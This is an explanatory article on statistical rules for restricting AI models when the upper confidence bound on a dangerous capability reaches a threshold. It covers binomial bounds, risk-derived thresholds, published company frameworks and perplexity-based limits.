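# Upper confidence bounds as triggers for restricting AI models

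## The rule and the terms it uses

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses "evaluation" to mean a structured test of what a model can do in a given domain. Test results are uncertain, and an upper-bound rule is one way to act on that uncertainty. The developer or regulator fixes a level of capability in advance, estimates a range for what the model can do, and restricts the model if the top of that range reaches the level, even when the best single estimate is below it. Restricting a model may mean withholding it, limiting who can use it, or adding safeguards.

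If a model fails all 20 attempts at a dangerous task, the best single estimate of its success rate is zero. But a model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail all 20 attempts in about 12% of such tests, so the tester cannot exclude a success rate above 10%. At the customary 95% confidence level, the upper bound on the success rate is about 14%. If the developer had decided beforehand that a 10% success rate is dangerous, it must now decide whether to restrict a model that nobody has seen do the task but that hasn't been shown to be incapable of it.

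### Three rules for one interval

Write L for the capability level, or the line: the value at or above which the developer means to treat a model differently. Write U for the upper bound, the top of the interval computed for the model's capability. The upper-bound rule is then

**restrict if U ≥ L.**

In the small case, U (14%) exceeds L (10%), so the developer restricts the model. U is a statistical bound, so the true value can be higher.

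L has to be a number on a measured scale, but the thresholds that developers publish are seldom that exact. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* describes a capability threshold as a specific capability at which a model without mitigations may pose unacceptable risk, and it lists how to determine that a model has crossed one as an open question. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a stricter standard for risk thresholds, under which several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on the same model. Companies do not yet meet that standard. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) find that companies' published thresholds differ substantially, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed one.

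The upper-bound rule has two obvious alternatives. A developer can restrict the model if the point estimate, the best guess from the test results, is at or above L. Or it can wait for stronger evidence and restrict only if the lower bound, the bottom of the interval, is at or above L. Suppose a model succeeds in 15 of 100 attempts. The point estimate is 15%, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 24%. Whether each rule restricts this model depends on the value of L.

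| Line (L) | Upper-bound rule | Point-estimate rule | Lower-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | restrict | restrict | restrict |
| 12% | restrict | restrict | do not restrict |
| 20% | restrict | do not restrict | do not restrict |
| 30% | do not restrict | do not restrict | do not restrict |

The rules part company only when the line falls inside the interval. A very precise test would make the choice between them almost idle.

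Inspectors who check scales or water samples against a legal limit have the same problem. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, describes all three rules under other names. "Simple acceptance" uses the measured value alone. "Guarded acceptance" passes an item only if the measured value is inside the limit by a margin for measurement error, which amounts to the upper-bound rule when the limit is a maximum. "Guarded rejection" fails an item only if the measured value is past the limit by such a margin. The guide applies guarded rejection to speeding tickets, with a limit of 100 km/h and a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2%. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding need a reading of at least 107 km/h. By the same arithmetic, police who had to be 99.9% sure that a driver was *within* the limit before letting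 him go would ticket anyone with a reading above about 94 km/h.

A false alarm means restricting a model whose true capability is below the line. A miss means failing to restrict a model whose true capability is at or above it. OIML points out that, with a given test, a wider margin reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

The upper-bound rule limits how often the developer misses a model whose true capability is at or above L. A miss happens only if U comes out below L, and U is then also below the true value. If its assumptions hold, a method with a 95% confidence level produces a bound that low in at most 5% of tests, so the developer misses such a model in at most 5% of tests. By the same reasoning in reverse, the lower-bound rule limits false alarms. The point-estimate rule limits neither. When the measured value is very close to L, the chance of a wrong decision can be as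 high as 50%.

That ceiling applies to the share of dangerous models that pass. The share of passing models that are dangerous can be higher. Suppose the line is a 10% success rate, and a developer releases a model only if it fails 29 attempts in a row, the fewest that bring a 95% upper bound below the line. Suppose also that half of all models tested have a true rate of 10% and half have a true rate of 5%. The dangerous ones pass about 5% of the time and the harmless ones about 23%, so roughly one released model in six is dangerous even though the rule is working as designed.

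### What a bare comparison hides

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates statistical reasoning in such arguments with an invented system. Testing and field data put the system's risk score at 0.18, which is below the organisation's risk threshold of 0.25, so the organisation accepts the system.

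The score of 0.18 does not show how much testing was done. Suppose the score were a plain failure rate. Nine failures in 50 trials give 0.18, and so do 90 failures in 500. The 95% upper bound is about 0.29 in the first case and about 0.21 in the second. A regulator who followed the upper-bound rule would restrict the first system and pass the second, though their scores are identical.

Lee and colleagues recognize the need for an interval in another template, which requires a risk rate at or below the threshold "within statistical confidence interval". That wording doesn't specify which end of the interval must be at or below the threshold. They also reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and repeatedly found underspecified acceptance criteria, so the gap in the example is not unusual.

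### Confidence, credibility and the two kinds of 95%

If a tester repeated the whole test many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, at least 95% of those intervals would contain the true value, given the method's assumptions. The 95% describes the method over many repetitions, not the probability that one particular interval contains the true value.

A credible interval contains the true value of a model's capability with a stated probability, given the test data and a prior. The prior is a probability distribution for the capability before the test, which the tester updates with the results. OIML uses probabilistic intervals of this kind and calls them coverage intervals.

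In the 20-attempt case, the two approaches nearly agree if the prior treats all success rates as equally likely. The credible upper bound is about 13%, and the confidence bound is 14%. If the tester also counts eight failures by an earlier, nearly identical model, the credible bound falls to 9.8%, just under a 10% line, and the developer may release. Whether it is reasonable to count those failures depends on how similar the two models are, which can't be determined from the 20 attempts.

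A policy that specifies only "95%" is also ambiguous, because the figure could refer to a two-sided interval or a one-sided upper bound. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its top is a one-sided 97.5% upper bound. A one-sided 95% upper bound allows the whole 5% at the top, so it equals the top of a two-sided 90% interval. Suppose the score of 0.18 has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.04. With the usual bell-curve approximation, the one-sided 95% bound is 0.246 and the top of the two-sided 95% interval is 0.258. The threshold of 0.25 lies between them, so the choice of bound determines whether the model is restricted.

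### Uncertainty, variation and forecast

The rule uses the upper bound on the present model's average score, which can differ from the top of other ranges reported with a test result. Suppose a developer sets the line at an average of 65, and a model averages 62 points over 20 runs of the same test. The range for single runs is 56 to 68, which covers 95% of them, and the range for the average is about 61 to 63. A forecast also puts the average for next year's model between 60 and 85. Only 63 is an upper bound on the present model's average, and it is below 65, so the developer does not restrict the model.

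The range from 61 to 63 expresses uncertainty about the model's present capability, and it narrows as the tester runs the test more times. Its meaning also depends on what the tester repeated. Twenty runs of one test, or twenty attempts at one dangerous task, provide little evidence of how the model would do on other questions or tasks of the same kind.

The range from 56 to 68 is variation between attempts. Models give different outputs on different runs, and a million more runs would measure that spread better without shrinking it. The spread matters because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts succeeds at least once in 30 attempts about 96% of the time. Whoever sets the line therefore has to specify whether it refers to one attempt or to a budget of attempts, and developers count attempts differently. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied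 and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares three published results. OpenAI's result concerned repeated runs at a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks on which the model had 30 tries each. In a Gemini report, a challenge counted as solved if any one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. These counts cannot all be treated as independent trials in one formula, and a reported 0% with no denominator does not establish that there were no successes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) bounds the chance of success within a whole budget of attempts for agents on multi-step tasks, but warns in its impact statement against treating such bounds as unconditional safety claims.

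The range from 60 to 85 is a forecast for a later model. It includes the forecaster's uncertainty about future training methods and the pace of progress, which testing today's model cannot remove. The Frontier Model Forum advises treating projections of how capabilities might evolve with caution and "as indicative only". A developer may well want such a range for planning, but including it in U for the present model would restrict that model because of what a later one might do.

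### Who has to prove what

The upper-bound rule is attractive because it counts ignorance against release. With a 10% line and a 95% upper bound, no test of 28 attempts or fewer can clear a model, even if the model fails every attempt. The lower-bound rule has the opposite bias. A single attempt can never lead to restriction, because even a success leaves the 95% lower bound at 5%. A developer eager to release therefore does best under the lower-bound rule by testing as little as it is allowed to. Under the upper-bound rule, the same developer has a reason to pay for more tests if it believes its model is harmless, because more tests without a harmful output reduce the upper bound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs at 0.57% after 520 prompts with no harmful output and at 0.14% after 2,100.

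This is a rule about the burden of proof, and it resembles other proposals. Wasil, Clymer and Krueger (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, argue that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives a practical reason for having developers identify adequate safety practices: the companies hold most of the expertise, and some of what their staff know is hard to convey even where the law requires them to share information. Several governments had by then set up AI safety institutes to build their own expertise, as the paper acknowledges, which weakens this reason but does not remove it.

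The argument from incentives has a flaw, however, because the rule rewards more testing even when the testing is poor. How much a model shows in a test depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and computing budget that testers use to bring out what it can do. A thousand attempts with weak elicitation give a narrow interval around an estimate that is too low. U reflects the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, but the rule does not penalize a developer for other gaps in its knowledge.

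The seriousness of missing a dangerous capability does not by itself justify always leaning towards restriction. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may include too many models in further assessment, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra test. That reasoning is persuasive when a false alarm leads only to another test. If a false alarm would keep a model from its users, the developer has to compare the harms of a miss and a false alarm, and the answer may differ from one danger to the next. No developer appears to apply the upper-bound rule in its pure form, though some have added safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous capability.

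The rule restricts harmless models when tests have too few attempts. If a model's true success rate is 5% and the limit is 10%, the developer will always restrict it after 20 attempts. The chance of a false alarm is 77% after 29 attempts and still 56% after 100. False alarms become rare only with several hundred attempts; at 500 the chance is below 1%. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Five hundred attempts may be cheap for an automated task, but they are not feasible when each one needs a human novice in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that realistic simulations of a threat are so expensive that developers may not be able to run them for every model. The rule is therefore most likely to restrict harmless models in fields where good tests are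 most expensive.

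## Fixing the capability level

Comparing U with L means little if L is set at the wrong level, however carefully a tester computes U. A developer can set L by working backwards from harm, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, rather than choosing it by instinct or copying a competitor.

### From tolerated harm to a number

The first step is to decide how likely a harm of a given size is allowed to be. Regulators in other industries already set such limits. American aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, whoever sets the limit also has to decide which harms count, over what period and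 against what baseline. Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the harm that AI adds. They would measure it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

The analyst then builds a risk model, which maps the ways a model's abilities could lead to the harm, and looks for the level of capability at which the estimated harm exceeds the limit. That level depends on safeguards and on who can use the model, so the same model may exceed it when anyone has access but not when only vetted customers do. Finally, the analyst has to translate that level into a test score.

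Suppose that 40 groups a year attempt an attack with a model's help and a regulator tolerates two successes, a success rate of 5%. If the test is easier than a real attack, so that a model scoring 10% on the test gives real attackers a 5% chance of success, then L is 10%. With 80 groups, L would be about 5%.

An analyst would struggle to find any of those numbers for a real threat. Koessler and colleagues note that there is little data from past incidents and that the reasons AI systems fail are poorly understood. Companies know their models and governments know about attackers, so neither has all the information needed. They conclude that, for now, a limit on risk should inform the choice of a capability threshold but not determine it. An upper-bound rule is much stricter. With L at 10%, it restricts a model whose U is 10.1% and passes one whose U is 9.9%, although the analyst may have had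 little reason to set L at 10% rather than 7%.

Koessler and colleagues also found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom asked how likely that harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a capability threshold too strict, since attackers may never get access to the model or society may improve its defences.

### A worked derivation for cyberattacks

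Anterola and colleagues work through these steps with numbers. They take their figure for tolerated harm, $1 billion, from California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI. The law applies that figure to a single incident, but they use it as a rough yardstick for a year's added harm. Their risk model multiplies the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then sums the results over ten kinds of attack, from phishing to national-scale sabotage. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year.

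The measure of capability is the share of runs in which a model completes TLO, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Both models date from April 2026, and no earlier model in the comparison had completed TLO.

The table shows the added harm per year at different completion rates. The paper gives the public-access figures for 0%, 20% and 60%, and the vetted-access figure for 60%. The remaining figures follow from the paper's formula if all other inputs stay the same.

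| TLO completion rate | Public access | Vetted customers only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $49.9 billion | $0.15 billion |
| 20% | $55.9 billion | $0.21 billion |
| 60% | $67.9 billion | $0.32 billion |
| 100% | $79.9 billion | $0.42 billion |

Neither column's range includes the tolerated $1 billion. With public access, a model that never completes the attack already causes about fifty times that much harm, mostly through phishing, fraud and common malware. With vetted access, even a model that always completes the attack stays below $1 billion. The derivation therefore gives no value of L on this scale, but it does give a target for access controls, which would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

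Anterola and colleagues accept that their threshold does not rest on the dollar calculation. They would trigger extra safeguards when a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero, because the first completions marked a real change and a threshold such as 5% would be harder to defend. The test would fix the budget at 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), because models do better with larger budgets and their performance shows no sign of levelling off.

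The requirement that the lower bound on the completion rate be above zero does not achieve its purpose, which is to stop one lucky run from deciding the outcome. A single success in 10 runs already puts the lower bound of an exact 95% confidence interval at about 0.25%.

A threshold of zero is also useless for an upper-bound rule, because U stays above zero however many runs a model fails. A developer who wants to use U must therefore justify a positive threshold. With no successes, a model needs at least 59 runs to bring its 95% upper bound below 5%. The paper lists three models with no completions as having success rates below 5%, but two of them had 10 runs and the third had 15, so their upper bounds are 26% and 18% respectively.

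Many of the inputs are guesses, as the paper acknowledges. The $500 billion estimate has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The paper sets the split among the ten kinds of attack to add up to the total, and it cites no source for the effect of access controls. To replace those guesses, an auditor would need to know how often identity checks let in the wrong customers, how often users get round a model's refusals, and how often accounts or model weights are stolen. The main calculation also leaves out the help that AI provides to defenders. The paper gives two estimates of the chance of completing a corporate intrusion, 60% from the simulated attack and 8.4% from multiplying estimates for each phase, and does not explain the sevenfold gap.

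They propose no working threshold for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody can check a model of them against experience, and no test is at once unsaturated, independently validated and complete from planning to release. They do sketch a possible threshold, in which experts would estimate how much AI improves an attacker's chances at each stage and a simulation would combine the estimates. The trigger would be an improvement above a set ratio, perhaps twofold, at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios. Read literally, this is an upper-bound rule, whereas the cyber trigger uses a lower bound.

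### Why most published thresholds are in words

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, catalogued twelve companies' safety policies in December 2025. Anterola and colleagues report that nine contained capability thresholds, but the leading companies mostly state theirs in words rather than numbers. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. If U is 14% on a test, nobody can calculate whether that is "meaningful".

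Companies themselves have trouble applying this language. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It added that many models already give "significant help" if the higher threshold is read literally. Anthropic does not accept that reading and has said it will probably revise the wording.

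A capability threshold can include a number and still be imprecise. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, one "Critical" trigger for AI self-improvement is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for "several months". The framework defines neither "generational improvement" nor "several months".

Anthropic's trigger is a doubling of the rate of progress, and OpenAI's is a fivefold increase. Anterola and colleagues compare the two by the extra progress each allows. A doubled rate over a year adds 12 months of progress, as does a fivefold rate over three months. But if "several" months in OpenAI's trigger means six, it allows 24 extra months, twice as much as Anthropic's.

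Writing thresholds in words is still useful because a score is tied to one test, and tests become too easy. Anterola and colleagues reject Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, as a measure because models already score about 93% on it. A written threshold, such as helping novices to make weapons, remains relevant when the test is obsolete. But someone must interpret the wording after seeing the results, when the company may have a product ready to sell. Koessler and colleagues favour setting limits in advance partly because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight.

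### A limit of two months

Two recent proposals would define the line numerically. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The post assumes that a good researcher working without AI takes about two months to write a paper that would be accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A model past that line could therefore do a substantial piece of AI research on its own.

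The post calls its two-month figure "somewhat arbitrary" and possibly too permissive, and does not derive it from an estimate of harm. It argues that a concrete commitment matters more than the exact number. This defence is reasonable because outsiders can check a precise line, and the post would have an independent body do the evaluation. But the choice of number has large consequences. A company that can check results cheaply may profit from a model that completes a two-month project one time in five. It could run thousands of copies of such a model before the 50% horizon reaches two months.

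The unit also needs a definition. Two months is about 340 hours if it means eight-hour working days, and about 1,460 if it means calendar time. If the horizon doubles every three and a half months, as the post assumes, it would take more than seven months to grow from the first figure to the second. Time horizons measure working time, so 340 hours is the more natural reading.

The larger difficulty is that the scale does not yet extend to two months. Anterola and colleagues noted that by May 2026 the strongest models could complete all but a few of the tasks in METR's test set. Until someone builds much longer tasks, a developer can compare U with two months only by extrapolating beyond the tests.

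### Perplexity as a common scale

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a measure that needs no tasks at all. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and the result is a base model, which they then train further to follow instructions and reason. Perplexity measures how well the base model predicts text that was not in its training data. For a text of N tokens,

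**log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p) over all tokens,**

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

OpenAI took its measurements on its own computer code. The middle column of the table converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming, as is usual, that the scores use natural logarithms.

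| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities at that level, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 47% | a later model: groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | expected: "further transformative capabilities" of unknown kind |

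Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. One example of such a milestone is a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning. He forecasts that new abilities will appear in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't propose that range as the limit.

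On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They wanted the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, but they gave no number. Altman described the plan on X as "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

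This reasoning sets a limit without first deciding how much harm to tolerate. Pachocki admits that he does not know which abilities will appear in the 0.68 to 0.70 range and that developers may not be testing for them. A limit on perplexity would be a precaution against abilities that nobody can yet name and that no risk model can therefore include. It would also remain usable for longer than ordinary tests. GPT-4 largely saturated the benchmarks of GPT-3's day, while OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout.

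Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure of capability. Developers use different test data and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It doesn't capture progress made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Finally, some of any text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Near that floor, small improvements in the score would mean larger gains in ability. If the floor were 0.5, a drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 27% of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.2, the same drop would remove about 12%.

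In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. The score is an average per token, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 2,000, summed over all the tokens in the same file. If one splits the file into 2,500 tokens and the other into 3,000, the first scores 0.80 and the second scores 0.67, which is below Pachocki's entire range.

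The objection rules out a limit stated per token, but dividing the total by the number of bytes gives both models the same score, about 0.29 bits per byte. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was not hard, and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, suggested bits per byte as a common measure. He also published a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, which uses OpenAI's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and which Microsoft had tested on OpenAI's data. The two companies' scores are therefore comparable, but most developers do not have that data. A company whose training data resembles OpenAI's code would also have an advantage, whatever the unit.

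The omission of later training is harder to correct. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the perplexity scores of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Most of the progress came from later training and from reasoning. A limit set a little below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have let GPT-5.2 through, though it is much more capable. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and on this evidence those evaluations would have to detect much of the increase in capability.

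### Which bound to use for perplexity

Lower log-perplexity means a more capable model, so the cautious comparison uses the lower bound of the confidence interval. A developer would restrict a model if that bound were at or below the limit. A developer who applied the formula U ≥ L to raw perplexity would restrict weak models and release strong ones.

Sampling error can be very small here. Suppose the limit is 0.70, a model scores 0.71, and the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5. With a million independent tokens, the 95% lower bound is about 0.708, which is above the limit, so the developer does not restrict the model. With 10,000 tokens, the bound is about 0.685, which is below the limit, so the developer restricts it. Tokens from the same file are not independent, so a million tokens may carry only as much information as a much smaller independent sample. Thezvi reports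 that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

More test data would narrow that interval but would not show what a model with a score of 0.71 can do. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance that the abilities he lists would appear at those scores. Thezvi doubts that the drop to 0.76 explains the leap in mathematics, since everything about the models was improving at the same time. The bound covers uncertainty about a model's perplexity, but uncertainty about whether a model with that perplexity is dangerous remains in the choice of limit.

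### Uncertainty in the line itself

Every way of choosing L leaves doubt about where danger begins. When L is derived from harm, the doubt starts with how much risk to tolerate. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. If harm rises in proportion to a model's success rate, moving from one end of that range to the other changes L by a factor of 100,000, which is far larger than the uncertainty in any test score.

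Analysts often respond to such doubt by choosing cautious values at every step, and the caution compounds. Suppose L depends on the number of attacks, the harm per attack and the gap between test and reality. For each, the analyst uses a value three times as bad as the best guess, with only a 5% chance that the truth is worse. Together, these values multiply the estimated harm by 27. If the factors are independent and have the usual skewed (lognormal) distribution, the chance that the true harm exceeds this estimate is about 0.2%. A multiplier of about 7 would have kept the chance at 5%, so the analyst has set L about four times too low for the intended level of caution.

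An upper-bound rule can then count the same uncertainty a second time. Suppose the best estimate is that models become dangerous at a success rate of 20%. The developer knows that test results can be off by five points, so it sets L at 15%. A model scores 12%, and the tester adds five points for the same test error to get a U of 17%. This is above L, so the developer restricts the model, even though its upper bound is below the level thought dangerous. To be released, the model would have to score below 10%, which is more than ten points under that level, although the test error is only five points.

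When the doubt about where danger begins is independent of the doubt about the model's score, adding both margins in full is still usually too cautious. Suppose that danger probably begins at 20% but could begin as low as 12%, and that a model scores 9% with an upper bound of 14%. If both limits are one-sided 95% bounds, a developer that sets L at 12% restricts the model, because its upper bound exceeds L. But independent errors seldom both go the wrong way at once, so the combined margin is only the square root of 8² + 5², or about 9.4 points. The model scores 11 points below the best estimate of the danger level, so the developer can be 95% confident that the model is below that level. Requiring the full 13 points means requiring nearly 99% confidence. Adding the margins in full would be right only if the two errors tended to occur together.

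A developer may have good reason to want 99%, but it should choose that figure openly. It can set L at its best estimate of where danger begins and compute a single margin for error in both L and the test. If it prefers a lower L, it should record which uncertainties that lower value already covers, such as abilities the tests may fail to bring out, so that the tester does not count them twice.

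## Upper bounds from pass rates and uplift trials

After fixing L, the developer has to calculate U from test results. The simplest result is a count of how many times a model succeeds, k, in n attempts at a dangerous task. A trial that compares people working with and without AI produces two such counts, and the bound on their ratio is much looser than the bound from a single count.

### The bound after a clean test

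Suppose a model's true success rate is p and its attempts are independent. It fails any one attempt with probability 1 − p, and all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean test becomes. U is the value of p at which that probability has dropped to α, the miss rate that the developer accepts:

**(1 − U)^n = α, which gives U = 1 − α^(1/n).**

With no successes in 20 attempts and α = 0.05, U is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. Clopper and Pearson published the method in 1934, and statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation.

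If the model fails every attempt, U is below L only when n exceeds ln α / ln(1 − L). For a 10% line and α = 0.05, the formula gives 28.4, so the test needs at least 29 attempts. For α = 0.025, it gives 35.01, so the test needs at least 36, because U would still be 10.003% after 35 failures.

For α = 0.05, U is roughly 3/n when U is small, because ln(1 − U) is then close to −U and −ln 0.05 is 2.996. This approximation is called the "rule of three". It gives 15% for 20 attempts and 3% for 100, which is slightly more cautious than the exact bounds of 13.9% and 2.95%. For α = 0.025, the numerator is 3.7.

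| Line (L) | Clean attempts needed, α = 0.05 | Clean attempts needed, α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 6 |
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 72 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the figure of 2,995 for software that flags AI-written text, where the event to bound is a false alert on a human-written document. It sets two conditions that apply equally to capability tests. The tester must fix n before seeing any results, and the trials must not share an origin, such as the same author.

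*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a real test of how often an automated evaluator accepted a signal where there was none. The tolerance, set beforehand, was 20%. The evaluator made no such errors on 20 components, so it passed with a U of 13.9%, below the tolerance.

Developers need fewer attempts if they choose a task at which dangerous models would succeed often, because L is then high. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* illustrates this with invented rates. Suppose a testing procedure draws out harmful behaviour 90% of the time from a dangerous model and 10% of the time from an acceptable one. One clean result then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark on which the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. A procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model provides no evidence about which kind is being tested.

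### Four methods, two verdicts

Many reports of test results use a simpler formula, the normal approximation, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed success rate p̂. The standard error is estimated as √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), and the multiple is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors of this kind for language-model evaluations with many questions.

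When a model fails every attempt, p̂ is zero, so the standard error and U are zero too. A developer who used this formula could clear any model that failed its only attempt, even one that would succeed nine times in ten.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that on a 20-question test of tool use, some intervals based on the normal approximation shrank to nothing and others extended beyond 0% or 100%. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this approximation only for large samples. Their paper, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommends two alternatives. The Wilson interval is also approximate but gives sensible results when the success rate is near zero. The Bayesian beta interval starts from a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely. After k successes in n attempts, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and U is its 95th percentile.

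The table compares the one-sided 95% bounds.

| Result | Normal | Wilson | Beta, uniform prior | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 11.9% | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 of 20 | 13.0% | 19.6% | 20.7% | 21.6% |
| 5 of 100 | 8.6% | 9.9% | 10.1% | 10.2% |

With a 10% threshold on the upper bound, a model that succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts passes under two of the methods and fails under the other two. A model that never succeeds passes after one attempt under the normal approximation, 25 under Wilson, 28 under the beta interval and 29 under the exact method. If a policy does not name its method, some results could therefore count as either a pass or a fail.

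Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, to see how often each method's interval contains the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions the method did worse. Wilson and beta intervals came close to the stated level at every test size. The exact interval contained the true rate more often than its stated level, so they consider it too wide.

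For an upper-bound rule, though, the developer needs to know how often the method clears a model that is just at the line, rather than its average performance over all success rates. If the line and the true success rate are both 10%, the normal approximation clears the model 12% of the time with 20 attempts. The figure is also 12% with 100 attempts, where the method clears any model with six successes or fewer. Both figures are more than twice the 5% that the developer accepted. The Wilson method, which clears a model after 25 attempts with no successes, would let through 7% of models at the line. Only the exact method keeps the miss rate at or below α for every possible success rate, so a developer that has promised a 5% ceiling should use it and accept its wider bounds.

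The exact method is less useful for showing that a model *is* dangerous. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when harmful outputs are rare, lifting the lower bound above zero can take an enormous number of samples. A rule based on the lower bound would leave such a model unrestricted.

### Leaving room for some successes

A test that requires zero successes produces many false alarms. If the model's true success rate is 3% and the threshold is 10%, the chance of at least one success in 29 attempts is 1 − 0.97^29, or 59%.

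The exact method also works when there are successes. After k successes in n attempts, U is the success rate at which the chance of k or fewer successes is α. The tester can therefore plan a longer test that allows some successes. The table shows how several plans perform with a 10% line and a one-sided 95% bound.

| Attempts | Successes allowed | Misses, true rate 10% | False alarms, true rate 3% |
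|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 59% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 40% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 28% |
| 89 | 4 | 5.0% | 13% |
| 100 | 4 | 2.4% | 18% |

The 100-attempt test makes both kinds of error less often than the 29-attempt test. It also passes the same models at 95% and 97.5% confidence, since four successes leave U below 10% at either level.

A test with 89 attempts produces fewer false alarms than one with 100. Both tests allow at most four successes, so the extra 11 attempts give a harmless model more chances to have a fifth. They also make the longer test less likely to miss a dangerous model. A developer that cares mainly about false alarms should choose the smallest number of attempts that allows a given number of successes.

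Testers should choose the number of attempts before they begin. If they plan 29, see one success and then continue to 46, the model gets a second chance to pass, and the risk of wrongly passing it exceeds the intended 5%.

### Twenty attempts at the same task

All these figures assume independent attempts. If the developer cares about a whole class of tasks, repeated attempts at one task are not independent, because the model may fail that task every time for lack of a skill that the other tasks do not require. Testers then have only one observation for estimating the share of tasks in the class that the model can do, and the 95% upper bound on that share after one failure is 95%.

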